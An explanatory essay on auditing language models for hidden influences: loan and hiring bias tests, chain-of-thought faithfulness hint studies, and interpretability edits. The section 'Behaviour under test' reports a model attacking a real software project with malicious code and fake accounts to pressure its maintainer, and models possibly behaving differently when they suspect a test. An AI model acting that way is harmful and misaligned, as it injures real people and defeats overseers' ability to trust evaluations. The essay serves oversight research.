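A common reply is that an audit changes a cue, such as a name or a sentence, rather than anyone's race, and measures how the decision-maker responds. This reply is especially convincing for a language model, because the application's text is all the model receives about the applicant. The auditor can establish that certain words make approval more likely without settling what race or religion is.

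But the reply narrows the claim to the effect of a cue in otherwise identical files, which is different from how a group fares in practice. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide applications, and applicants from a minority religion have lower average incomes, which reduces their approval rate by 10 points, while the mention of their religion raises it by 3.7. The model then approves them 6.3 points less often than other applicants, even though the cue helps them. Neither the 3.7-point effect nor the 6.3-point gap alone shows whether the bank treats them fairly. Arcuschin and colleagues accept this limit. They use "bias" for any systematic effect on decisions, and leave it to others to judge whether a particular effect is wrong.

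The auditor should therefore describe the factor in terms of what the edit changed. The loan test supports the claim that the edits to religious affiliation influenced Claude's decisions. A broader claim about religion would be more convincing if other cues, such as a place of worship or a charity, had similar effects.

### Hiring bias in realistic settings

An audit's result also depends on the text around the edit. Karvonen and Marks gave models real IT résumés that differed only in the name and pronouns, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four versions of an instruction not to discriminate. In a simple setting, the racial gap was 2 points or less for four models with public weights. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral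 Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates.

Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they were given the same details and had to answer only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning. They returned when Karvonen and Marks also told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10 per cent, although the researchers had to use the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test. Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

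The gap may have grown partly because the realistic prompts created more close calls. Mistral Small accepted 87 per cent of candidates in the simple setting and 40 per cent in the realistic one. A small push towards acceptance changes few decisions when the model accepts nearly everyone. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that all the résumés are equally strong and the name shifts the log odds of acceptance by the same amount in both settings. A gap of 2 points at 87 per cent acceptance would become about 4 points at 40 per cent. The observed gap was 11 points, so the added text probably also made the model respond more strongly to the name.

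Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the gaps, but similar gaps remained in the three commercial models after the researchers removed those statements. Details from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction. The researchers could not identify which part of the added text mattered, or predict which combination of instructions would produce a gap.

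A paired-input test that finds no effect is therefore evidence only about prompts like those in the test. A bank's auditor should use the bank's own instructions and a sample of its own applications, and repeat the test when the instructions change. The auditor should also check that the sample includes enough borderline applications. Under the original top-10-per-cent instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost every candidate, so changing the name could hardly have changed the decision. Karvonen and Marks relaxed the instruction until the model accepted 39 per cent of candidates, and found that it chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than white and male ones.

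## When stated reasoning omits a factor

In the loan audit, edits suggesting that the applicant belonged to a minority religion made Claude more likely to approve the application. To show that this influence was hidden, an auditor also has to establish that Claude's stated reasons omitted religion, and searching the opinions for the word is not enough to do that.

### Citing, repeating, dismissing and leaving out

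Stated reasoning omits a factor if no part of it presents the factor as counting for or against the decision. Suppose an applicant mentions that she belongs to a Hindu temple, and a bank's model approves her loan. These invented opinions treat her religion in four different ways:

| Treatment | Opinion | Omitted as a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Cites it | "Her debts are high, but her commitment to her temple suggests she is reliable. Approve." | No |
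| Repeats it | "The applicant is a nurse and belongs to a Hindu temple. Her debts are high, but her job is secure. Approve." | Yes |
| Dismisses it | "Her temple membership did not affect this decision. Her debts are high, but her job is secure. Approve." | Yes |
| Leaves it out | "Her debts are high, but her job is secure. Approve." | Yes |

If the model would have rejected her without the mention of the temple, the last three opinions all omit a factor that changed the decision, and the one that dismisses her religion also misstates its role.

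Researchers disagree about how to classify reasoning that mentions a factor but dismisses it. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, sort chains of thought by whether the model relied on a factor, discarded it or did not mention it, and count only the first group as faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues define verbalisation so that a dismissal counts as disclosure, but they don't apply this definition consistently. When Grok 4.1 Fast called an applicant's heritage "irrelevant to financial underwriting", they attributed the resulting exclusion to their filter over-reacting.

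A dismissal is more useful to an overseer than silence because it gives the overseer a factor to test. But if it counted as disclosure, a model could pass the audit by denying every influence. The auditor can avoid this by reporting the four treatments separately. Some opinions will still be hard to classify. "Strong ties to her community" might refer to the temple or to something else in the file, and Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their filter misses such indirect references.

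### Early experiments on people and models

Psychologists studied the same problem in people long before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a choice with a plausible theory of its cause because they can't observe the actual cause.

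Miles Turpin and colleagues applied this kind of experiment to chain of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they gave the correct option the same letter in every worked example in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to choose that letter on a new question, and wrote detailed arguments for it even when it was wrong. Biased prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models hardly ever mentioned the bias.

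### Experiments with hints

Later experiments mostly use hints, which are additions to the prompt that point to a particular answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. They tested two reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

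In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the design with 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered 498 questions, mostly on academic subjects, first without a hint and then with each of six hints. All the hints for a question pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influencing a model only if the model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought gave the hint as a reason.

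| What the prompt claimed about the answer | Answers changed | Hint disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is correct | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question's data list it as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

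The models disclosed the hint in 69.7 per cent of these 10,276 cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's number of active parameters was almost unrelated to how often it disclosed hints.

The sixth hint moved the suggested answer to the first position. It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of the disclosure rates because it added no text for a classifier to look for. Of the hints, it most resembles a case's place in a queue, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how often models disclose factors of that kind. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that even reasoning models rarely mentioned subtle cues such as the order of the answers.

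In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8 per cent of the hints that influenced it, almost twice the rate that Yanda Chen's team had found. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed and that the classifiers used different criteria. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that the model became more likely to disclose hints.

Reasoning models can also disclose a factor in two places, the chain of thought and the final answer. In a rough keyword count, Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the model to select one option, so a short answer may have contained no reasons. Still, a bank that shows its customers only the final answer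 can't count what the model wrote in its chain of thought as disclosure to them.

### Scoring only the answers that changed

Both hint studies measure disclosure only among answers that changed to the suggested option. This makes sense because a model unaffected by the hint has no influence to disclose. But it selects cases by their outcome, as studies that score only correct answers do, so the disclosure rates apply only to the answers that changed.

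A hint can influence a model without changing its answer. For example, it might make a model more likely to repeat its first answer when it could easily have chosen another. Disclosure rates leave out these cases because they cover only runs in which the hint changed the answer. Those runs also differ between models. Hints changed the answers of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B in 44.6 per cent of runs and those of MiniMax-M2.5 in 20.2 per cent, so comparing their disclosure rates partly means comparing their responses to different questions.

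All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, which may also have given models more reason to mention them. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers found DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that reasoning models mentioned a cue more often when it pointed away from the correct answer. A hidden influence in a loan decision needn't conflict with the rest of the file, so the rate for misleading hints may overestimate how often a model would disclose that influence.

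Some answers may have changed by chance. Young used settings meant to make responses repeatable but ran each version only once, so the results don't show how much the responses still varied. Each question had two wrong options that no hint suggested, and the number of answers that changed to those options gives a rough estimate of how many changed by chance. If 100 answers moved to the suggested option and 10 moved to each of the other two, about 10 of the 100 would probably have moved without the hint.

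### How the classifier changes the score

Researchers also need a way to decide whether each chain of thought discloses the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. The first searched for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested", and classified 74.4 per cent of cases as disclosing the hint. The second ran the same search but had three language models vote on any text without a match, which raised the figure to 82.6 per cent. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, classified 69.7 per cent as disclosing it.

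The first figure is doubtful because Young's word search results for each type of hint average about 82 per cent when weighted by the number of cases. The other two classifiers' results are internally consistent and differ by 12.9 points.

Most of that difference comes from texts that mention a hint without giving it as a reason for the answer. In a typical response, the model mentions that the professor suggested B, then analyses the chemistry and says that it also arrives at B. The word search counts this as disclosure, but Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the text presents the analysis as the reason. For the professor hint, the second classifier found disclosure in 97.3 per cent of cases and Claude in 53.9 per cent. In 883 cases the second classifier found disclosure and Claude did not, while the reverse happened in 2.

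Young considers both readings defensible. Claude's reading fits a claim of hidden influence better, because a model can repeat a factor without giving it as a reason. In the chemistry example, the model presents its own analysis as the basis for B, although it had chosen a different answer without the professor's hint.

Claude was generally the stricter classifier, but it found more disclosure than the second classifier for the hint in the data tags, 69.9 per cent against 60.4. In one of these cases, it counted a remark that D fitted "the expected format" as a reference to the tags, which is a doubtful reading. Without human labels, we cannot tell how often either classifier was wrong.

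The choice of classifier can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models with the second classifier (98.9 per cent) and seventh with Claude (68.3 per cent). OLMo-3.1-32B, from the research institute AI2, rose from ninth to third. A disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without the classifier's exact instructions. A sample labelled by people would show which kinds of text the classifier gets wrong.

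### Does an unreported hint make the explanation unfaithful?

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take unreported hints as evidence that a chain of thought does not explain the answer. In their view, a faithful explanation identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how these led to the conclusion, though it need not list every internal calculation. An explanation that omits a hint that changed the answer fails this test because the hint was causally important. They consider this a practical danger because about 22 per cent of the 1,000 papers they examined relied on chain of thought as an account of what the model had computed.

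Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A language model carries out many processes at once, and a short text must omit most of them. The chemistry in an explanation might accurately describe part of how the model reached B even if the professor's hint also mattered. They think the hint test measures whether a model reports a cue that the experimenter already knows about, which is narrower than faithfulness.

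Much of this disagreement is about the word "faithful". Both sides accept that the text can leave out something that changed the answer, which is all a hidden influence requires. The reply is a good objection to concluding that the rest of the text is worthless because one factor is missing, but it is a weaker defence of the omission itself. If an applicant's religion changed a loan decision, an opinion that discusses only her debts leaves out what she would most want to know.

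Some explanations are also false. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which researchers added the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that ended in 4. An analysis of its internal workings showed that it had started from the hint and chosen an intermediate value, 0.8, to produce that answer. The written calculation was more than incomplete, because it presented the steps in the wrong causal order.

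As evidence that the stated reasoning was incomplete, Zaman and Srivastava sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. The chance was close to 90 per cent for a professor's hint with 16 responses from Google's small Gemma 3 4B model. They conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness comes from limits on how much the model writes.

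But sampling more responses raises this chance even if nothing about the explanations improves. If each response has an independent 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that random variation would have raised the chance of a mention by a similar amount for every type of hint, whereas it barely rose for hints in data tags or in patterns of black squares. However, the models almost never mentioned those hints in a single response, and a chance of 0.2 per cent per response reaches only 3 per cent over 16 responses. The results show that a model can sometimes report the professor's hint, but an applicant who receives one letter from the bank doesn't benefit from 15 others they never see.

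Their classifier was also unreliable. Only 36 per cent of the texts it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31 per cent of the texts that did mention it. Some of the explanations counted as omitting the hint must therefore have mentioned it. When they repeated two of their other tests using only texts with no hint-related words, they reached the same conclusions.

Barez and colleagues respond in one sentence that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness, but that any notable amount of it is dangerous. That is a reasonable position for someone deciding whether to rely on chain of thought alone, but it doesn't establish how often ordinary explanations leave out something important.

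How often a model discloses planted hints may be a poor guide to whether it will disclose influences such as religion or ethnicity. James Chua and Owain Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which had no comparable reasoning training. Arcuschin and colleagues then tested two Alibaba models on loan applications. Both were built on the same base, but only one had reasoning training. Each cited about 97 per cent of the factors that significantly affected its decisions, and each had three hidden influences. Most of the cited factors were probably ordinary ones such as income, but the comparison gives no evidence that reasoning training makes a model more open about religion or ethnicity.

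### Influence through the reasoning

A factor can change a decision by changing the reasoning that leads to it. In the loan audit, Claude treated Miguel Garcia's debts as decisive in one version of his application but not in the other, although the figures were the same. If the mention of religion caused the difference, it did so by changing how much weight Claude gave the debts. In that case, the discussion of debts helped produce the decision but didn't explain why they counted for more in one version.

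Zaman and Srivastava measured this indirect route with a method called causal mediation analysis. A researcher can paste a chain of thought into a model's context and have the model answer from there, which makes it possible to combine a question without a hint with reasoning that the model wrote after seeing one. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability that the model then gives the suggested answer. Averaged over many questions,

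direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

Suppose the model gives the suggested answer 10 per cent of the time when it sees the question without the hint, along with the reasoning it wrote for that question. Adding the hint to the question but keeping the same reasoning raises the rate to 30 per cent, so the direct effect is 20 points. Removing the hint but using the reasoning the model wrote when the hint was present gives 45 per cent, so the indirect effect is 35 points. In this example, most of the hint's influence passes through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint.

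With a professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, although the analysis covered only explanations that the classifier had marked as not mentioning the hint. The relative size of the direct and indirect effects varied, but the direct effect was usually larger for hints in data tags, which state the answer outright. With these hints, the reasoning of a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, made the suggested answer less likely.

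These results suggest that a chain of thought can influence the model's choice, rather than only justify it afterwards. The omission is no less serious, because an influence that works through the reasoning may be harder to notice when the conclusion follows from the reasons given. In an example from Arcuschin and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash assessed the same university application under the names Christopher and Christina Taylor, and either assessment would look reasonable on its own. Gemini called Christopher's SAT score of 1130 a "significant hurdle" and rejected him. It admitted Christina, reasoning that the same score might not fully reflect her ability.

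A direct influence sometimes leaves a contradiction that a reader can notice without knowing about the cue. Balasubramanian and colleagues found chains of thought that argued for the correct answer and then abruptly gave the other one. In one, a model explained that a door was closer to the camera than a refrigerator, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer.

To detect the indirect route, an auditor has to compare opinions across many pairs, because a difference within a single pair, such as Christopher and Christina, may be due to chance. Suppose a model calls a debt ratio of 38 per cent excessive in 60 per cent of its opinions on applications that mention no temple, and in 40 per cent of its opinions on the same applications with a temple added. Religion then affects how the model assesses debt, even if the model never cites religion in its opinions.

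### Testing the 30 per cent threshold

Arcuschin and colleagues treat an influence as hidden if the model cites the factor in at most 30 per cent of the discordant pairs. A pair counts towards this rate if the model cites the factor in either of the two opinions. The rate for religion was 12.4 per cent. The exact threshold makes little difference to their results, since only 8 per cent of the factor-model combinations they checked at this stage had rates between 20 and 40 per cent.

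The choice of pairs matters more. Some discordant pairs are chance reversals, in which religion had no influence for the model to disclose. Including them can understate how often the model disclosed religion's influence on the decisions that religion did change.

The size of this effect depends on how many reversals religion caused. The calculation below is not one of Arcuschin and colleagues' results. It uses counts worked out from their published figures, once for the 2,500 applications they state and once for the 1,490 that they more probably used, and it makes three assumptions:

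- Chance reversals went equally often in each direction.
- The edit never turned an approval into a rejection for the minority religion, so the surplus of reversals in its favour is the number that the edit caused.
- Every citation of religion occurred in a reversal that the edit caused.

| | 2,500 applications | 1,490 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | 355 | 126 |
| Reversals in which Claude cited religion (12.4%) | 44 | 16 |
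| Reversals caused by the edit | 92 | 56 |
| Disclosure among caused reversals | 48% | 29% |
| Caused reversals without disclosure | 48 | 40 |

On these assumptions, Claude disclosed the influence of religion in between a quarter and a half of the decisions that religion changed, rather than in an eighth. The third assumption is the most generous to Claude. If Claude cited religion equally often in caused and chance reversals, the disclosure rate for caused reversals would still be 12.4 per cent. If it cited religion only in chance reversals, that rate would be zero.

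The 30 per cent threshold can be lenient. With 355 reversals, Claude could have cited religion in 106 without exceeding it. The edit caused only 92 reversals, so the audit could have reported a hidden influence even if Claude had cited religion in every one of those. With 126 reversals, Claude could have cited religion in 37 of the 56 that the edit caused and still not exceeded the threshold.

The claim about religion still holds, because Claude didn't cite religion in at least 40 of the reversals the edit caused, whichever total is used. Dropping the second assumption would only raise that number, since the edit would then have caused more reversals. Sampling error could move it by about 20 in either direction. The evidence therefore supports the claim that religion changed some of Claude's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons, but not the stronger claim that Claude rarely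 disclosed religion's influence.

The evidence for ethnicity is much clearer. Claude cited it in only 1.7 per cent of discordant pairs, those in which the decision reversed. The published effect and p-value imply that there were about 150 reversals and that the edit caused about 89 of them. Claude therefore cited ethnicity in about 3 reversals. Even if the edit caused all three, Claude would have disclosed ethnicity in only about 3 per cent of the decisions that ethnicity changed.

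Classifier errors could change all these rates. Arcuschin and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the classifier, and it agreed with two human annotators' consensus on 84 of 100 opinions. It was wrong on 10 per cent of the opinions the annotators found clear and a third of those they found ambiguous. It reported nonexistent citations more often than it missed real ones. False positives could account for much of the 12.4 per cent for religion, in which case Claude disclosed it less often than the table indicates.

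Repeated runs would give a better answer than any fixed threshold. Suppose an auditor runs one application 100 times in each version, and the model approves it 80 times with the temple and 50 times without. Ignoring sampling error, the temple made the difference in at least 30 of the 80 approvals. If only 10 of the 80 opinions cite religion as a reason, the auditor can conclude, without identifying the individual cases, that at least 20 approvals depended on the temple even though their opinions didn't cite religion.

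## What behavioural evidence leaves undetermined

An audit can show that mentioning a Hindu temple changed some of a model's loan decisions, and that the model's opinions did not cite religion as a reason. Comparing decisions isn't enough to explain why the influence exists or to show that the model is hiding it, though people often make such claims. If the audit finds no influence, the comparison also isn't enough to show that the model is unbiased or will treat real customers the same way.

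### From an influence to its mechanism

Even if the order of the Israeli parole hearings changed the rulings, hunger or tiredness may not have been the reason. Danziger and colleagues recorded when the judges stopped to eat, but did not measure hunger or tiredness. The breaks averaged 38 minutes in the morning and 57 minutes at lunch, so judges who ate usually rested as well.

The researchers did try to separate the passing of time from the number of decisions. When their regression included both, only the number of decisions predicted the rulings. This counts against hunger, which should grow by the minute however many cases the judge has heard. But the two variables had a correlation of 0.72, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. In an ordinary regression, a correlation of r between two predictors multiplies their standard errors by

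1/√(1 − r²) = 1/√(1 − 0.72²) = 1.44.

Daljord and colleagues also found no effect of elapsed minutes in the same data, estimating 0.00 per minute in log odds with a standard error of 0.01. Taken at face value, these rounded figures are still consistent with the odds of parole falling by about two thirds over an hour, so time may matter.

Danziger and colleagues suspected that the judges were mentally depleted, meaning that making decisions had used up a limited mental resource. A depleted judge would then choose the easier option and leave the prisoner in prison. As evidence that refusing is easier, they noted that written refusals averaged 47 words and written grants averaged 90.

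Daljord and colleagues drew another prediction from this theory. If granting parole takes more effort than refusing it, a grant should make parole less likely in the next case than a refusal would. They found the opposite. In their regression, the log odds of parole fell by 0.42 with each further place in the session and rose by 0.36 with each grant so far. A refusal therefore cuts the odds of parole in the next case by about 34 per cent, while a grant cuts them by only 6 per cent, because its net effect on the log odds is −0.06.

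Differences between sessions could produce the same result in this test. In the earlier example of a judge who grants 60 per cent of requests on half the days and 20 per cent on the rest, the next request succeeds 50 per cent of the time after a grant and 33 per cent after a refusal, even though no ruling affects the next. Daljord and colleagues allowed for differences between judges, which reduced the average effect of past grants from 0.36 to 0.17. The effect remained clearly positive for two of the eight judges, and only one judge fitted all the theory's predictions. They did not allow for differences between the same judge's good and bad days, which weakens their evidence against depletion.

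Broader theories of fatigue are still possible, partly because they rule out so little. For example, a tired judge who relies on first impressions could become harsher or more lenient. A court could learn more by assigning breaks at random, some with food and some without. If rulings recovered equally after both, food would not be the reason for the recovery.

### The argument from size

Glöckner gives another reason to doubt depletion, which is that the fall in the grant rate was too large. He expressed it as d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A fall from 65 to 5 per cent divides the odds of parole by

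(0.65/0.35) / (0.05/0.95) = 35,

and a standard conversion then gives

d = ln(35) × √3/π = 1.96.

This is more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. When 23 laboratories tested depletion on 2,142 people, they found a d of 0.04, which was not significantly different from zero. An earlier review of many experiments, corrected for the tendency to publish positive results, estimated d at between −0.10 and 0.25.

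If the grant rate starts at 65 per cent, a d of 0.04 would lower it to 63 per cent and a d of 0.25 would lower it to 54 per cent. Depletion as strong as that found in laboratories could therefore account for 2 to 11 points of a 60-point fall.

This is a good argument against depletion as the whole explanation, but there are reasons not to conclude more from it. Glöckner accepts that real work may deplete people more than laboratory tasks do. The newer parole records, in which the grant rate fell from about 60 to 30 per cent, give a d of only about 0.7. Also, d in the laboratory compares the effect of depletion with the differences between people, while d in the parole data compares the effect of order with the differences between cases. If most requests were close calls, a slightly stricter judge would refuse many more of them, and d would be large.

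The argument also leaves open whether the order of cases affected the rulings at all. Order could have had an effect in some other way, for example if judges compared each prisoner with the previous one. Or a small depletion effect could have combined with confounding and the judges' time management to produce a large fall.

### What a null result rules out

An auditor who finds no effect has ruled out only effects big enough for the audit to detect. Take an audit of 2,500 loan applications, each in two versions, in which the model's decisions differ in 14 per cent of pairs. If the 350 discordant pairs split evenly, the estimated effect is zero. Its standard error is

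√(0.14 / 2,500) = 0.0075,

or 0.75 percentage points, so the 95 per cent margin is 1.96 × 0.75, about 1.5 points either way. A bank that decides 100,000 applications a year from members of one religion could still be approving or refusing 1,500 of them because of their religion.

Testing many factors widens the margin. The loan audit corrected for 84 tests, which raises the margin's multiplier from 1.96 to about 3.4 and the margin itself to 2.5 points. Narrowing the margin takes many more pairs, because precision grows only with the square root of their number. Reducing the uncorrected margin from 1.5 points to 0.5 takes nine times as many pairs, or 22,500. Making the model's answers less random sometimes takes less effort. If that lowered the share of discordant pairs from 14 to 3.5 per cent, the margin would halve.

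A finding of "no significant effect" is therefore uninformative without its margin of error. The auditor should decide in advance which effects are too small to matter, for example those below 1 point, and report no meaningful effect only if the whole confidence interval lies within that range. With that threshold, an audit with a margin of error of 1.5 points could never support that conclusion, even if the estimate were exactly zero.

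An influence can also be missing from the results because nobody tested for it, and combinations of factors are especially easy to miss. A model might count part-time work against women and equally in favour of men, so a test of part-time work averaged over all applicants would find no effect. The 152 factors in the loan audit form 11,476 possible pairs. Testing each pair on two versions of 2,500 applications would take more than 57 million decisions.

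### Behaviour under test

Audit results may not carry over to ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, faced this problem when investigating an incident in one of its cybersecurity exercises. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated, so one suspected cause was that it had mistaken them for part of the exercise.

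In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. In long tasks like this one, a summary periodically replaces the record of the model's earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was using the real internet. They let the model continue 25 times at each of nine levels of added information, from none to all 16 pieces. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

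The additions changed the model's answers but not its actions. With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would cause harm and was outside the exercise, but it attacked as often as before. It attacked in all 25 runs with 16 additions, which puts the true rate at 86 per cent or more, with 95 per cent confidence. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

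The replay is strong evidence that Mythos 5 did not attack only because it lacked information about the target, but it is weaker evidence about whether treating the target as simulated caused the attack. The researchers controlled what the summary contained but not what the model concluded from it, and Mythos 5 sometimes still reasoned that the maintainer was simulated. It often gave bad arguments for this. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" but acknowledge that they have only indirect evidence of how training might have produced it.

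In a second experiment, the researchers gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. Of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did so in one of 300 runs and Opus 5.5 in none of 300. But the newer models also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) much more often than Mythos 5, which raised it in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at recognising tests.

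Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it would be in ordinary use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32 per cent of runs, but in 89 per cent its output stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had treated them as real.

Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test only partly solves the problem. If a model never attacks in 300 runs but mentions a test in 240 of them, the other 60 are consistent with an attack rate of up to about 5 per cent. Those 60 may also be unrepresentative, since a model might start to suspect a test only once it has considered an attack. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. Randomly varying how much the task looks like a test avoids selecting runs by what the model wrote.

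A bank's auditor can make a simpler check by rerunning a sample of real applications, unedited. If the same version of the model, with the same instructions, approved 70 per cent of them in ordinary use but approves only 60 per cent in the audit, something about the audit has changed its behaviour.

### Concealment or ignorance

When a decision-maker leaves an influence out of its stated reasons, it may be hiding the influence or may have no way of knowing about it, and the record can look the same in either case. When Arcuschin and colleagues planted influences in a model, no one could have told from its decisions and opinions alone that it had instructions to hide them.

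False statements are ambiguous too. Anthropic investigated four other incidents in which the instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. If Claude called its targets simulated, it may have been relying on its instructions.

Questioning the model can provide some evidence of whether it knows about an influence. If a loan model correctly predicts that it would be less likely to approve an application without the mention of the temple, it has some access to that influence, so ignorance is a less convincing explanation for the omission. Mythos 5 could likewise say, when asked, that its attack would harm a real person, but that doesn't show it was deliberately deceiving anyone during the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have worked better for direct questions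 than for long, difficult tasks. A wrong prediction is harder to interpret, because the model may be unaware of the influence or hiding it.

Evidence of concealment would be stronger if the model disclosed less when it expected scrutiny. An auditor could test this by telling the model, in a random half of runs, that a compliance officer will read its opinions. If its decisions stay the same but it cites religion less often in those runs, ignorance of religion's influence becomes a poor explanation for the omissions. Even then, the model may have learned only that formal opinions don't discuss religion.

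### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers who can examine a model's internal calculations can sometimes find a factor that its explanation leaves out. Zaman and Srivastava studied explanations that never mentioned a hint from a Stanford professor. They used a method called the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate calculations into words. At some points, words from the hint were among the five most likely, often where the model wrote "however" or began a numbered step. The model's calculations therefore contained information about the hint while it wrote an explanation that didn't mention it. This doesn't show that the model deliberately left the hint out, or that the information at those points affected its answer.

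Altering the calculations is a stronger test of cause. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender in hiring. Each layer of a language model represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about white people and for texts about Black people. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gave them a direction associated with race, and they found one for gender in the same way. They then edited the activations as the model read each résumé:

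v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction (with length 1), v·u is how far v extends along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average values of v·u. If those averages are 3 and 1, then b is 2, and the edit sets v·u to 2 for every résumé and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

After the researchers edited four models with public weights, the gaps in interview rates, which had been as large as 11 percentage points, always fell below 2.5 points and usually below 1. The same edit greatly reduced the gap when only a college signalled the candidate's race, even though the researchers had found the direction using different texts. This is good evidence that the models were responding to race and not just to the college's prestige. Someone who reads only a model's explanations can miss such an influence. Claude 4 Sonnet, which the researchers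 did not edit, changed its decisions on 63 résumés when they changed the candidate's race or gender, but never acknowledged either in its reasoning for those decisions.

This interpretation assumes that the direction represents race and little else. If the two sets of texts also differed in another way, such as in the social class that some names suggested, the direction could include that difference too. The interpretation also assumes that the edit leaves the rest of the model's processing intact, because a model that responded less to everything in a résumé would also show a smaller racial gap. Removing the directions entirely left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Moving the activations to the midpoint did much less damage, lowering scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points and changing average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points.

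Detecting a factor in a model's activations is weaker evidence of its influence than changing the factor and seeing the output change. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted an error in a model's chain of thought and let it continue. From the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B, a simple classifier predicted with 75 per cent accuracy whether the model would ignore the error, correct it or follow it. But pushing the activations along the direction the classifier used did not change the model's response at any strength they tried. Pushing along a combination of eight directions changed the response in only about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the error. An auditor who detects an applicant's religion in a loan model's activations therefore hasn't yet shown that religion affects the decision.

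Even a successful edit would not reveal whether an omission was deliberate. If neutralising religion in the activations closes the approval gap, religion was affecting decisions, whether or not the model was hiding it. To investigate concealment, researchers would have to look for whatever keeps religion out of the opinions. They might find an edit that makes the model cite religion without changing its decisions. They would then have to show that the edit had removed a tendency to hide the influence, and had not just made the model more likely to write about religion.
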